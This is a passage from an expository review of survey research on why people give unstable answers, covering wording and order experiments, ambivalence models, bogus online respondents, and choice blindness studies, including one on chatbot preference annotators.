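People may also have mixed their votes on purpose. Suppose a voter thinks of the As as one party, whose candidates will all turn out well or all turn out badly. Voting for three As and one B guarantees her at least one good choice. Another voter might simply dislike giving one side every office. Both are following a plan, and they might answer a single question the same way every time. (If the offices have nothing to do with each other, spreading votes offers no such protection. It lowers the expected number of good choices from 3 to 2.5 and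 leaves the result just as uncertain.)

Jenke and King describe a classroom version in which candidate A has a 70% chance of being better in each of ten elections. They report that people who wouldn't vote for A every time give explanations that sound close to probability matching. But a person who says she would give seven votes to A and three to B may be describing a deliberate split. Another of the eight experiments has the same problem. It let people divide ten votes between two candidates in a single election, so a voter could split them seven to three every time to show how strongly she preferred one candidate, without any randomness.

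Two of the experiments are less open to this objection because participants answered a question about one election, made some other choices, and then answered the question again. One candidate had a 60% chance of being better in the first of the two experiments and a 90% chance in the second. But the two candidates' odds were swapped when the question was repeated, so a person who missed the swap and chose the same candidate again would have seemed inconsistent.

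Probability matching also doesn't easily explain the nine-in-ten experiment. It predicts that 18% of people (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) would choose the better candidate once and the worse one once. None of the eight results was below 45%. If Jenke and King scored this experiment like the others, far more people were inconsistent than matching predicts, and carelessness is a plausible reason.

These experiments are good evidence that many people don't reliably choose the option they have been told is probably better. They are weaker evidence about why people change their answers in ordinary surveys, where nobody tells a respondent that there is a 75% chance she supports a congestion charge.

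Jenke and King also base an argument for randomness on pairs of candidates who differed on all six of the attributes listed. About 20% of people changed their choice between such candidates. Random utility predicts very little instability when one option is much better than the other, so they conclude that it can't fully explain these changes. But two candidates can differ on every attribute and still be equally appealing. A voter might prefer one candidate's party and the other's age, education and personal qualities.

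### Haste and distraction

If people change their answers because they aren't paying attention, researchers could reduce instability by getting them to concentrate or by excluding those who don't. Some of the instability seems to come from haste. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent two seconds on a choice changed their answer about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. The rate fell as people took longer, but levelled off at 22% after about 10 seconds.

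People who answer quickly may differ from others in many ways, so Jenke and King also randomly assigned time limits. Instability was about 50% with a two-second limit and 26% with a six-second limit. This shows that too little time makes answers less stable.

They also asked how preoccupied people had been before the survey with worries such as money, health or their partner. About a third said "very" or "fairly". People who were very preoccupied spent nearly five seconds less on each choice than those who weren't preoccupied at all, and their instability was 13 percentage points higher. Preoccupied people were also less consistent in a separate survey that repeated four ordinary questions about abortion.

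But instability was still 21% among people who weren't preoccupied at all. It was also about 21% among people who said their minds hadn't wandered, compared with about 31% among people who said their minds had. Jenke and King therefore recommend filtering out hurried and preoccupied people, but expect considerable instability to remain. Clayton and colleagues also found little sign that inattention explained their results.

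It is hard to be sure, because a person can look at a table for 20 seconds while thinking about something else. Jenke and King's attempts to make people think harder had mixed results. In a survey of 205 people that allotted 10 to 40 seconds to each choice, instability fell notably as the time increased. When they varied the time only for the repeated choice, the fall was not statistically significant. In a survey of 110 people, asking respondents to explain and argue for their choices made no detectable difference.

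Even people who are paying attention may look at different things each time. Jenke and King used webcams to track the eyes of 609 people as they made the same choice twice. The more a person's gaze differed between the two occasions, the more likely they were to change their answer.

Some of the difference in gaze came from the equipment. To measure how much, Jenke and King had the webcam track the same video of one respondent twice. The two recordings differed by 258 on their scale even though the eye movements were identical, while recordings of live respondents differed by an average of 653. This suggests that people take in different parts of the same table each time, much as they may recall different considerations when they answer an ordinary question.

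### Question complexity and age

In their largest survey, of 3,521 people, Jenke and King compared 11 questions that took different amounts of time to answer. Instability was close to zero for a question about gender and 26% for the choice between candidates. It reached 53% for a long question asking people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between tougher environmental regulation and less burden on business.

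The number of options explains some of this. A person who picks randomly from seven options will change her answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% for two options. A move from 3 to 4 on the scale also counts as a change, even though the person's opinion may be almost the same.

Still, Jenke and King advise researchers to write simpler questions to make answers more stable. This advice is in tension with their claim that measurement error isn't the main cause of instability, because if a simpler question would make people more consistent, the original question caused some of the inconsistency. They classify complexity as a source of intrinsic stochasticity, arguing that harder questions make people's thinking more random. Achen could have said much the same about vague questions, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the problem.

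Clayton and colleagues varied the complexity of realistic choices between profiles and found no systematic effect. The two results are compatible, because a question about gender and a seven-point policy scale differ in complexity far more than two tables of candidates do.

Instability was also 11 percentage points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. Older people took longer to answer, were less preoccupied and reported less mind-wandering. Clayton and colleagues also often found that younger people were less consistent. In panel studies, however, Alwin and Krosnick found that older people gave less reliable answers. The questions were different, and older people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with them, so neither result necessarily applies to surveys in general.

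### Mistakes or mixed feelings

Clayton and colleagues attribute changed answers to mistakes. In their model, each person has a definite preference between the two profiles but reports the wrong one with probability τ. If mistakes on the two occasions are independent, the chance of a changed answer is 2τ(1 − τ). This is Jenke and King's formula, with τ as the probability of choosing the less favoured option. Under this model, if 25% of answers change, about 15% of all answers are mistakes.

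Suppose 60% of people in a survey choose candidate A. If 15% of all answers are mistakes, about 64% of people really prefer A, because 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.15 is about 0.60. Clayton and colleagues would therefore correct the survey's figure to 64%.

But the same answers would appear if 64% of people were undecided but leaned towards A, choosing it 85% of the time, while the other 36% chose A 15% of the time. Both figures would then be correct, because 64% is the share who lean towards A and 60% is the share who would choose A on a given day.

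## Experiments that change a question's wording, order or setting

In a split-sample experiment, researchers divide a survey's respondents at random and ask each half a different version of a question. The halves should be alike apart from chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question. Nobody answers twice, so the memory of a first answer can't affect a second. Researchers can measure how far a change of wording moves the percentages, but they can't tell which people would have answered differently.

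### Forbidding speeches and not allowing them

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of his respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. About 62% would not allow the speeches, but only about 46% would forbid them.

If everyone who would forbid the speeches would also refuse to allow them, around 16% of Americans would neither forbid nor allow them. This makes little sense legally, because a speech that isn't forbidden is allowed, but someone can withhold approval from a speech without wanting the police to stop it. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. So the two questions draw attention to different features of the same policy.

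Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. By then fewer Americans wanted to stop such speeches, but people were still much more willing to "not allow" them than to "forbid" them.

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

Since the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey has asked some respondents whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and has asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the early years, about a fifth to a quarter of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little, compared with more than 60% of those asked about assistance to the poor, and the gap has stayed large.

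"Welfare" suggests particular government benefits, while "assistance to the poor" could include homeless shelters or job training. A person who wants to cut cash benefits and build more shelters can give opposite answers to questions about the two without contradicting herself.

Neither wording makes clear who would receive the money, and people's answers depend heavily on who they think it is. YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens about help for particular groups, randomly calling it "welfare" or "assistance" (*Government Welfare*, 2024). Across both wordings, 60% thought homeless people received too little, compared with 22% for immigrants. A respondent who pictures a homeless veteran when she hears "the poor" and an immigrant when she hears "welfare" is judging two different policies.

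### Communist and American reporters

Question order can change answers much more than it did with the Monetary Control Bill in the first section. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let in communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters.

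Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute this effect to a norm of evenhandedness. Most Americans wanted Russia to admit their reporters, and after saying so, they found it hard to refuse the other side's reporters the same right. The policy is the same in both orders, but respondents asked about American reporters first have been reminded of a reason to support it. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller.

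Stark and colleagues retested the same kind of effect between 2013 and 2015 by asking whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute money to political campaigns. This table shows the share of Americans who said yes.

| Group and date | Asked about this group first | Asked about this group second |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, 1947 | 13.3% | 23.6% |
| Businesses, 2013–15 | 37.0% | 43.1% |
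| Unions, 1947 | 23.2% | 16.3% |
| Unions, 2013–15 | 43.4% | 37.8% |

Americans preferred unions to businesses in both periods. Thinking about the first group moved their answer about the second closer to their view of the first, so businesses got more favourable answers when they came second and unions got less favourable ones. Stark and colleagues argue that this should happen only if people accept the norm, view the two groups differently, and haven't already thought of the comparison when they answer the first question. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people didn't clearly favour one group over the other, the order made no significant difference.

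### Considerations at the top of the mind

A person who gives a different answer after an earlier question may not have changed her mind about anything. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a model that explains both these effects and the instability of answers to identical questions. It has three assumptions:

- **Ambivalence:** most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
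- **Accessibility:** chance partly decides which considerations come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.
- **Response:** people answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind.

Suppose a man holds five considerations in favour of a congestion charge and three against, all equally strong and equally likely to come to mind. If he recalls three, there are 56 possible sets. In 40 of them, at least two considerations are in favour, so he has about a 71% chance of saying yes. If he recalls only two, he may get one on each side, in which case we can assume he picks an answer at random.

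| Considerations recalled | Chance of a yes | Chance of a changed answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 47% |
| 3 | 71% | 41% |
| 5 | 82% | 29% |
| All 8 | 100% | 0% |

His considerations are the same in every row, but the more of them he recalls, the less often he contradicts himself.

Now suppose an earlier question reminds him of one consideration against the charge, so that it is certain to be among the three he recalls. He will say yes only if the other two are both in favour. That happens in 10 of the 21 possible pairs, so his chance of saying yes falls from 71% to 48%. A reminder would make no difference to someone with eight considerations in favour and none against, because he has no objection to be reminded of (though the question might give him a new one).

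The model therefore predicts that question order mainly affects people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study by Tourangeau and colleagues, which found that earlier questions affected only the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Their answers moved by an average of 19 percentage points, from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending.

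### The 1987 pilot study

Zaller and Feldman tested the first assumption with a pilot study for the American National Election Studies. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May 1987 and to 360 of them again in June. They asked about guaranteed jobs and living standards, government services, and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main phrases in the question before answering it. Coders classified each remark as favouring one side, the other or neither.

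Among people who explained their answers afterwards, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among people who discussed the question first, about 75% did. These figures count anyone who made a remark like "that's a tough question" as ambivalent. On a stricter measure, the share of the second group who voiced at least one consideration on each side over the two interviews was 63% for jobs, 69% for services and 71% for aid to black Americans.

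Some of this conflict may come from coding errors. Coders disagreed about 10% to 15% of remarks, though not always about which side a remark favoured. If they put just 5% of remarks on the wrong side, a person who made six remarks, all on the same side, would have about a one in four chance of appearing conflicted. But errors at that rate couldn't account for most of the people who voiced both sides.

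A single interview often didn't reveal the conflict. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an earlier report on the pilot study, found that about 40% of people who discussed the question before answering it voiced opposing considerations in one interview, compared with about two-thirds over both. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

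If considerations determine answers, people whose remarks all favour one side should also give more stable answers. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks across both interviews all favoured one side gave the same answer twice, compared with 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced. The evenly balanced group had only 7 to 11 people per issue.

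This evidence for the model is weaker than it looks because it is partly circular. A person who has just said yes will probably give reasons for yes, and if she says no a month later she will probably give reasons for no. Her remarks will then seem mixed because her answer changed, even if they influenced neither answer. The people who spoke before they answered provide a fairer test, and among them the difference was smaller: 73% to 88% of those with one-sided remarks gave the same answer twice, compared with 54% to 63% of those with balanced remarks. Zaller and Feldman blame coding errors for the weaker result, which is plausible because remarks about a phrase are harder to classify than reasons for an answer.

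Discussing a question first did not make people's answers more stable. The prediction was that people who did so would recall more considerations and therefore give more stable answers, as in the lower rows of the table above. Among the least politically aware, answers about guaranteed jobs correlated at 0.45 between interviews when people discussed the question first, compared with 0.68 when they answered in the usual way.

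The comparison wasn't fair, because only people who answered in the usual way were offered a "no interest" option. In that half, 38% of the least aware gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the other half, so that half lost many of the people most likely to give unstable answers. Zaller and Feldman also consider a less convenient explanation, that more thought can produce a less representative sample of what people believe. Experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who analyse their reasons recall too many arguments and too few feelings.

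The pilot study also left unclear whether people average their considerations at all. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman leaned towards the view that one dominant consideration decides the answer. People's answers in May predicted their answers in June better than the balance of their May remarks did, which would be odd if an answer were an average of the considerations behind those remarks. By 1992 they allowed for both possibilities, since a person who recalls only one consideration has nothing to average. Allowing for both makes the model more realistic but harder to test.

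The model also allows for few stored opinions. Zaller and Feldman accepted that some people have entirely consistent considerations, and Zaller later wrote that his 1992 version of the model does not account for some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### The same reminder before both questions

If people change their answers because different things come to mind, reminding them of the same thing each time might make them more consistent. Jenke and King tested this with the repeated choices between candidates described in the previous section. As a reminder, one group saw the same question just before the first choice and again just before the repeat. The control group had no repeated reminder. Jenke and King tried five reminders. One was another choice between candidates, and the other four suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, race or gender, or with certain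 personal qualities.

The reminders changed people's answers to individual questions but barely affected how often people contradicted themselves. Jenke and King conclude that priming by different considerations is not a major cause of instability.

This is good evidence against one version of the model, in which whatever comes just before a question largely determines what the person thinks about. If that version were right, an identical reminder should have removed most of the instability. But Zaller and Feldman's model doesn't require that result, because a reminder fixes only one of the considerations that come to mind, and the rest still vary by chance.

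The congestion charge example shows how little difference that might make. Suppose half the public hold five considerations for the charge and three against, the other half hold three for and five against, and everyone recalls three when asked. With no reminder, 50% say yes and 41% change their answer when asked again. If the survey reminds everyone of the same consideration in favour before both questions, the share who say yes rises to 69%, but the share who change their answer falls only to 37%.

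Instability falls by only four points overall because the reminder has opposite effects on the two halves. It drops from 41% to 24% among people who already lean towards the charge, but rises from 41% to 50% among people who lean against it, because they are now almost evenly torn. A survey of a few hundred people would usually miss an overall change this small.

The choice of task also makes the test less decisive. Zaller and Feldman attribute unstable answers to the search through memory for relevant considerations, which people have to do when they answer a question about government services. People comparing two candidates in a table have most of those considerations on the screen. A stronger test would use ordinary policy questions and record what people were thinking about both times they answered.

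Jenke and King list averaging over whatever considerations happen to be salient as one possible source of the randomness they attribute to people. But their experiment makes it unlikely that survey researchers could get rid of most instability by controlling what comes before a question.

### Agreeing by habit

Some answers, unlike those discussed so far, don't reflect even part of what the person thinks about the issue. For example, the man from the first section agrees with nearly anything an interviewer reads out, a habit called acquiescence.

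Researchers can detect this habit by changing the form of a question. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports a split-sample test in the 1974 General Social Survey, which gave some people a statement to agree or disagree with and gave others the same question in another form. The form affected people's answers, and the effect was generally still there when the survey repeated the experiment in 1982. A bias that lasts for eight years won't show up as a change in the percentages from one survey to the next.

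Acquiescence can't explain Rugg's result, because it would have narrowed the gap between the two wordings. A person who says yes to everything would allow the speeches under one wording and forbid them under the other, which would lower the share who don't allow them and raise the share who forbid them.

### Cheering for a party

People may also answer a factual question in a way that makes their party look good. For example, supporters of a president may say unemployment fell during his term even if they suspect it rose. Researchers call this expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

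One way to detect answers given out of party loyalty is to pay people for accuracy. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, and offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount by saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from people who had no firm belief and gave the answer that suited their party.

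The payments may make people look more insincere than they were. A respondent who wants the money might give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, even if she doesn't believe it. The method also works only for questions that have a correct answer. If a voter exaggerates her dislike of a housing policy because the other party proposed it, researchers can't pay her for answering accurately, because they can't check how much she dislikes it.

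Because party loyalty is so stable, a voter may give the answer about unemployment that favors her party in both March and May, and so appear to have a settled belief about it.

### Bogus respondents

Opt-in polls recruit people who sign up online, often in return for small rewards. Some rush through surveys for the money without trying to answer truthfully. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) looked for such people among 11,114 respondents to an opt-in survey in November 2024.

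The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Yet 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 9% to have received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% to have served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% to use a social media platform that Pew had invented. In all, 18% said yes to at least one. On a separate set of 15 yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon characteristics, 7% said yes to 10 or more.

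Bogus respondents can also create what looks like an order effect. When the answer that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay in the country legally was listed first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it was listed second. If this difference came entirely from people who always pick the first answer, they would make up 9% of the sample. After Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the difference fell from 9 points to 4, so at least part of it came from people whose answers weren't opinions about immigration.

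Repeating a question would expose people who click at random, but not people who always say yes. Suppose 7% of a sample say yes to everything, and nobody in the sample has been to space. When asked whether they have been to space, 7% will say yes, and the same people will say yes in a second survey. Response instability will be zero and reliability will be 1, although every yes is false.

Mercer suggests that many respondents who said yes to 10 or more of the 15 questions simply name the winner when asked how they voted. In this group, those who claimed to have voted for Donald Trump in 2024 outnumbered those who claimed to have voted for Kamala Harris by 30 percentage points. The survey randomised the order of the candidates, so these respondents weren't just choosing the first name. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34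 to 51 points. People who name the winner could give the same false answer every time until the next election.

Repeating a question doesn't catch people who give the same false answer each time, so researchers need another check, such as a reversed question, a trap question or an outside record. Checking against records can still make a sample worse. When Mercer kept only the people he could match to a file of registered voters, the share who said yes to 10 or more questions rose from 7% to 12%. This happened because matching excluded the roughly half of the sample who had declined to give their name and address, most of whom were genuine respondents. Polls that recruit a random sample offline largely avoid these false answers, because people can't sign themselves up.

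### What one wording can represent

People can answer one wording of a question sincerely and consistently, and their answers can still be a poor measure of how much support a policy has. If a newspaper in 1941 had reported that 46% of Americans wanted to forbid speeches against democracy, it would have reported the answers to that question correctly, but it would have been badly wrong to add that everyone else was willing to allow them.

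Answers to a single wording are more useful for comparing people than for measuring the overall level of support. Stark and colleagues found strong support for the form-resistant correlation hypothesis, which holds that changing the form of a question changes the percentages but leaves the relationships between answers and other characteristics much the same. If women are ten points more favourable than men under one wording, they should be about ten points more favourable under another. For the same reason, a pollster who keeps the wording and order fixed can track changes over time, even if the level of support in any one year depends on the wording.

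Some order effects differ in size between groups. Mercer found that the order of the answers about undocumented immigrants made a difference of 15 points among respondents who said they were aged 18 to 29, compared with 9 points in the whole sample. A comparison between age groups in that poll would therefore depend on which answer came first. Mercer attributes the larger difference mostly to bogus respondents who claim to be young.

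Someone who would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them might say no to either question every time she was asked. She would look like a firm opponent of free speech if asked only about allowing them, and a firm defender of it if asked only about forbidding them. A researcher would have to ask her both questions, rather than repeat one, to find out that she is in between.

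## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

Zaller and Feldman asked people to explain their answers and treated the explanations as a sample of the considerations behind those answers. A pollster who follows a question with "Why do you say that?" does much the same. Both rely on people knowing what produced their answers.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and actions. In their view, someone who explains why she did something is usually reporting a theory about what would plausibly make a person act that way, not observing the cause. When the theory is wrong, she is confabulating, which means sincerely giving a reason that was not the real cause of her choice.

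Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts, such as what they are feeling or planning. They also expected people to explain their behavior correctly when the real cause was obvious. A man who says he jumped because of a loud bang is right, but a bystander would give the same explanation. To show that he has access to the cause, he would have to explain his behavior more accurately than the bystander could.

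### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next, 31% the third and 40% the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained their choice by citing qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

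Most of the people who denied that position influenced them could have been right. If position had made no difference, each pair would have attracted about 13 people, so the two pairs on the right would have attracted about 26 between them. They attracted about 37, so position may have decided only 11 choices, or about a fifth.

In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether position was the cause. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers the pair she has just looked at unless it seems worse than the one before. She will tend to choose a pair on the right, but only because of how the pairs seemed to compare, which is the reason shoppers gave. Position would affect her choice by setting the order in which she looked.

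*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which some people watched a film next to noisy construction work and others watched it in quiet. People who heard the noise said it had made the film less enjoyable, but their ratings were as high as the other group's. In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that a person who takes part in only one version of an experiment can't know how they would have behaved in the other. Equal averages also don't prove that each person was mistaken. The noise may have lowered some people's ratings while others rated the film more generously to allow for it.

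In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson accepted that the original claims had gone too far.

### Asking people to explain a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which shoppers had given the wrong reason. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University avoided this problem by getting people to explain choices they hadn't made.

An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter then put the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked him to pick it up and explain his choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a hidden extra card to give him the face he had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Otherwise, they usually explained why they preferred the face in their hand, sometimes citing features that the face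 they had chosen didn't have.

Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice that one's recorded answer has been swapped for another. Most people have no lasting opinion about two strangers' faces, so a stronger test would use opinions they care about.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and uncovered reversed versions of the statements. The ratings stayed where they were, so a person who had agreed that the government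 should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

The experimenter asked participants to read out three of the statements, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. People corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot and accepted the rest. The share noticed rises to 47% if we count people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed 31% when their original answer was at one end of the scale.

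Hall and colleagues also had three raters judge people's opinions from transcripts of their explanations, without knowing the original answers. The raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings that people had accepted, and at 0.59 with ratings that hadn't been altered. People's explanations therefore conveyed opinions they had never expressed at least as clearly as their own.

Some of these people may not have contradicted themselves. In one principle, protecting citizens' personal integrity was more important than promoting their welfare, and in the reversed version it was less important. Someone who thinks the two are equally important can disagree with both versions and honestly defend either answer. Any participants who agree with nearly everything would have agreed with the reversed version too. This explanation works less well for concrete issues, such as whether to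 permit surveillance, but people also missed about half of the reversals on those issues.

### Changing votes before an election

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) used a similar trick late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Experimenters asked people whether they would vote for the left-wing or right-wing coalition, and how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the coalitions differed, such as raising petrol taxes. While each person answered, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original.

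The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 people and asked them to explain roughly four of the altered answers. People corrected 22% of the altered answers. The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. For 92% of people, the total favoured the side they had originally opposed, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions moved towards that side by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points in a control group of 47.

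Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of people were open to changing sides, whereas polls at the time put the undecided at about 10%. But the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment, and 6% who started undecided and then picked a side. Only 10% switched coalitions, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. These people had also just seen what looked like their own handwriting showing that they agreed with the other side on policy, and it would be reasonable for them to give that some weight.

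Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people tested in person detected 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, but nobody who started with a preferred candidate switched. Some said the questions didn't touch on their political beliefs, or that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party.

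Rieznik and colleagues also ran an online version, in which 2,472 people completed the survey with altered answers and missed 55% of the alterations. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The online version was a weaker test because it moved answers only just past the midpoint of the scale. But the two versions together suggest that people can lose track of their answers about individual policies and still be sure how they will vote.

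### Whether the new opinion lasts

People who accept an altered answer might just be going along with the experimenter. If so, they should return to their original opinion when asked again. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments with 140 and 232 people.

Participants rated 12 political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half only had to confirm each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, and people corrected about half of the alterations. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

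This table shows how often people's new ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones.

| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted, experiment 1 | 73% | 41% |
| Not altered, experiment 1 | 11% | 12% |
| Altered and accepted, experiment 2 | 67% | 47% |
| Not altered, experiment 2 | 13% | 17% |

The rows for unaltered answers show ordinary response instability, which is far too low to explain the shifts in accepted answers.

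But these figures exaggerate the effect of the alterations. People tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less confident about, and those answers might have moved more anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the tablet altered answers at random. On that comparison, an alteration moved people's ratings by 12 or 13 points on average after a few minutes. A week later, a small effect remained, averaging about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

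Giving reasons may make the effect larger, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the new opinions last. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who explained the answer initially moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people persuade themselves with their own arguments. However, people who had to give reasons also corrected more alterations, so the alterations they accepted may have involved weaker opinions. Across all altered answers, giving reasons made a difference of only about 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer also didn't move further.

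### Who notices

In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) studied when people correct altered answers. They altered three political answers for each of 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of the alterations. The only clear predictor of correction was how extreme the original answer was. People weren't clearly more likely to correct an alteration if they considered the issue important, were interested in politics, enjoyed difficult thinking or liked to be consistent.

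The study had 118 participants, so it could have missed modest effects. In the larger of the 2018 experiments, people were also more likely to correct an alteration if they had been confident in their original answer or did well on a short test of careful reasoning. Political involvement again made no detectable difference.

When people in the 2019 study corrected an answer, their new rating was on average within 10 points of the original. They evidently had a good idea of what they thought, but they were less good at explaining what had happened. For about 37% of the corrections, they gave an explanation such as having misread the question, and for 34% they blamed the equipment. For the other 29%, they said they had changed their minds, though many were presumably returning to their original opinion.

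Later studies have extended the method to new topics. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, used false feedback to make Americans see themselves as more open to rival presidential candidates, at least for the moment. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used it to manipulate religious attitudes in three studies.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested a task that AI companies use to train chatbots, in which people read two replies and choose the better one. Fifty people made such choices and then explained them, but Wu sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if it were their choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

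A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that an annotator preferred the reply she is defending. The 91% figure is not an error rate for the choices used to train chatbots, though, since nobody normally swaps the replies.

### Noticing without saying so

All these studies count a swap as unnoticed if the participant doesn't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) suspected that many people notice but don't say so. They had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs on a computer, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

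People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When Grassi and colleagues later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs, they identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened when they saw a swapped photograph, whether or not they reported the swap. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

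The memory test may overstate how much people noticed at the time. Someone who learns about the swaps might remember choosing a lake and then talking about a mountain, and only then work out what happened. The results also depended on the pictures. In a second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

People are probably less likely to notice a change and keep quiet about it when researchers alter opinions. In the 2012 study, people rating current issues had several chances to say afterwards that they had suspected something, but their answers added only 1.4 percentage points to the share of reversals detected. If people in the 2018 experiments had noticed and kept quiet, most of them should have gone back to their original opinion on the paper questionnaire a few minutes later. Grassi and colleagues caution that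 their results may not fully apply to studies that use magic tricks instead of computers.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Choices between faces, using cards | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions | 41% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Opinions on election issues | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | Political opinions | 40% |
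| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Political opinions | 48% and 50% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | Political opinions | 58% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between faces, on a computer | 60% |
| Wu | Choices between chatbot replies | 9% |

The rates for faces range from 13% to 60%, so the procedure may matter as much as the subject. The rates vary partly because people speak up more after several swaps. In Grassi and colleagues' photograph experiment, only 24% reported the first swap. The share of unreported swaps is best read as an upper limit on the share people fail to notice.

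### Judgments without reasons

In choice blindness experiments, people give many reasons for an opinion they may not hold. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues studied people who were sure of their opinion but ran out of reasons for it.

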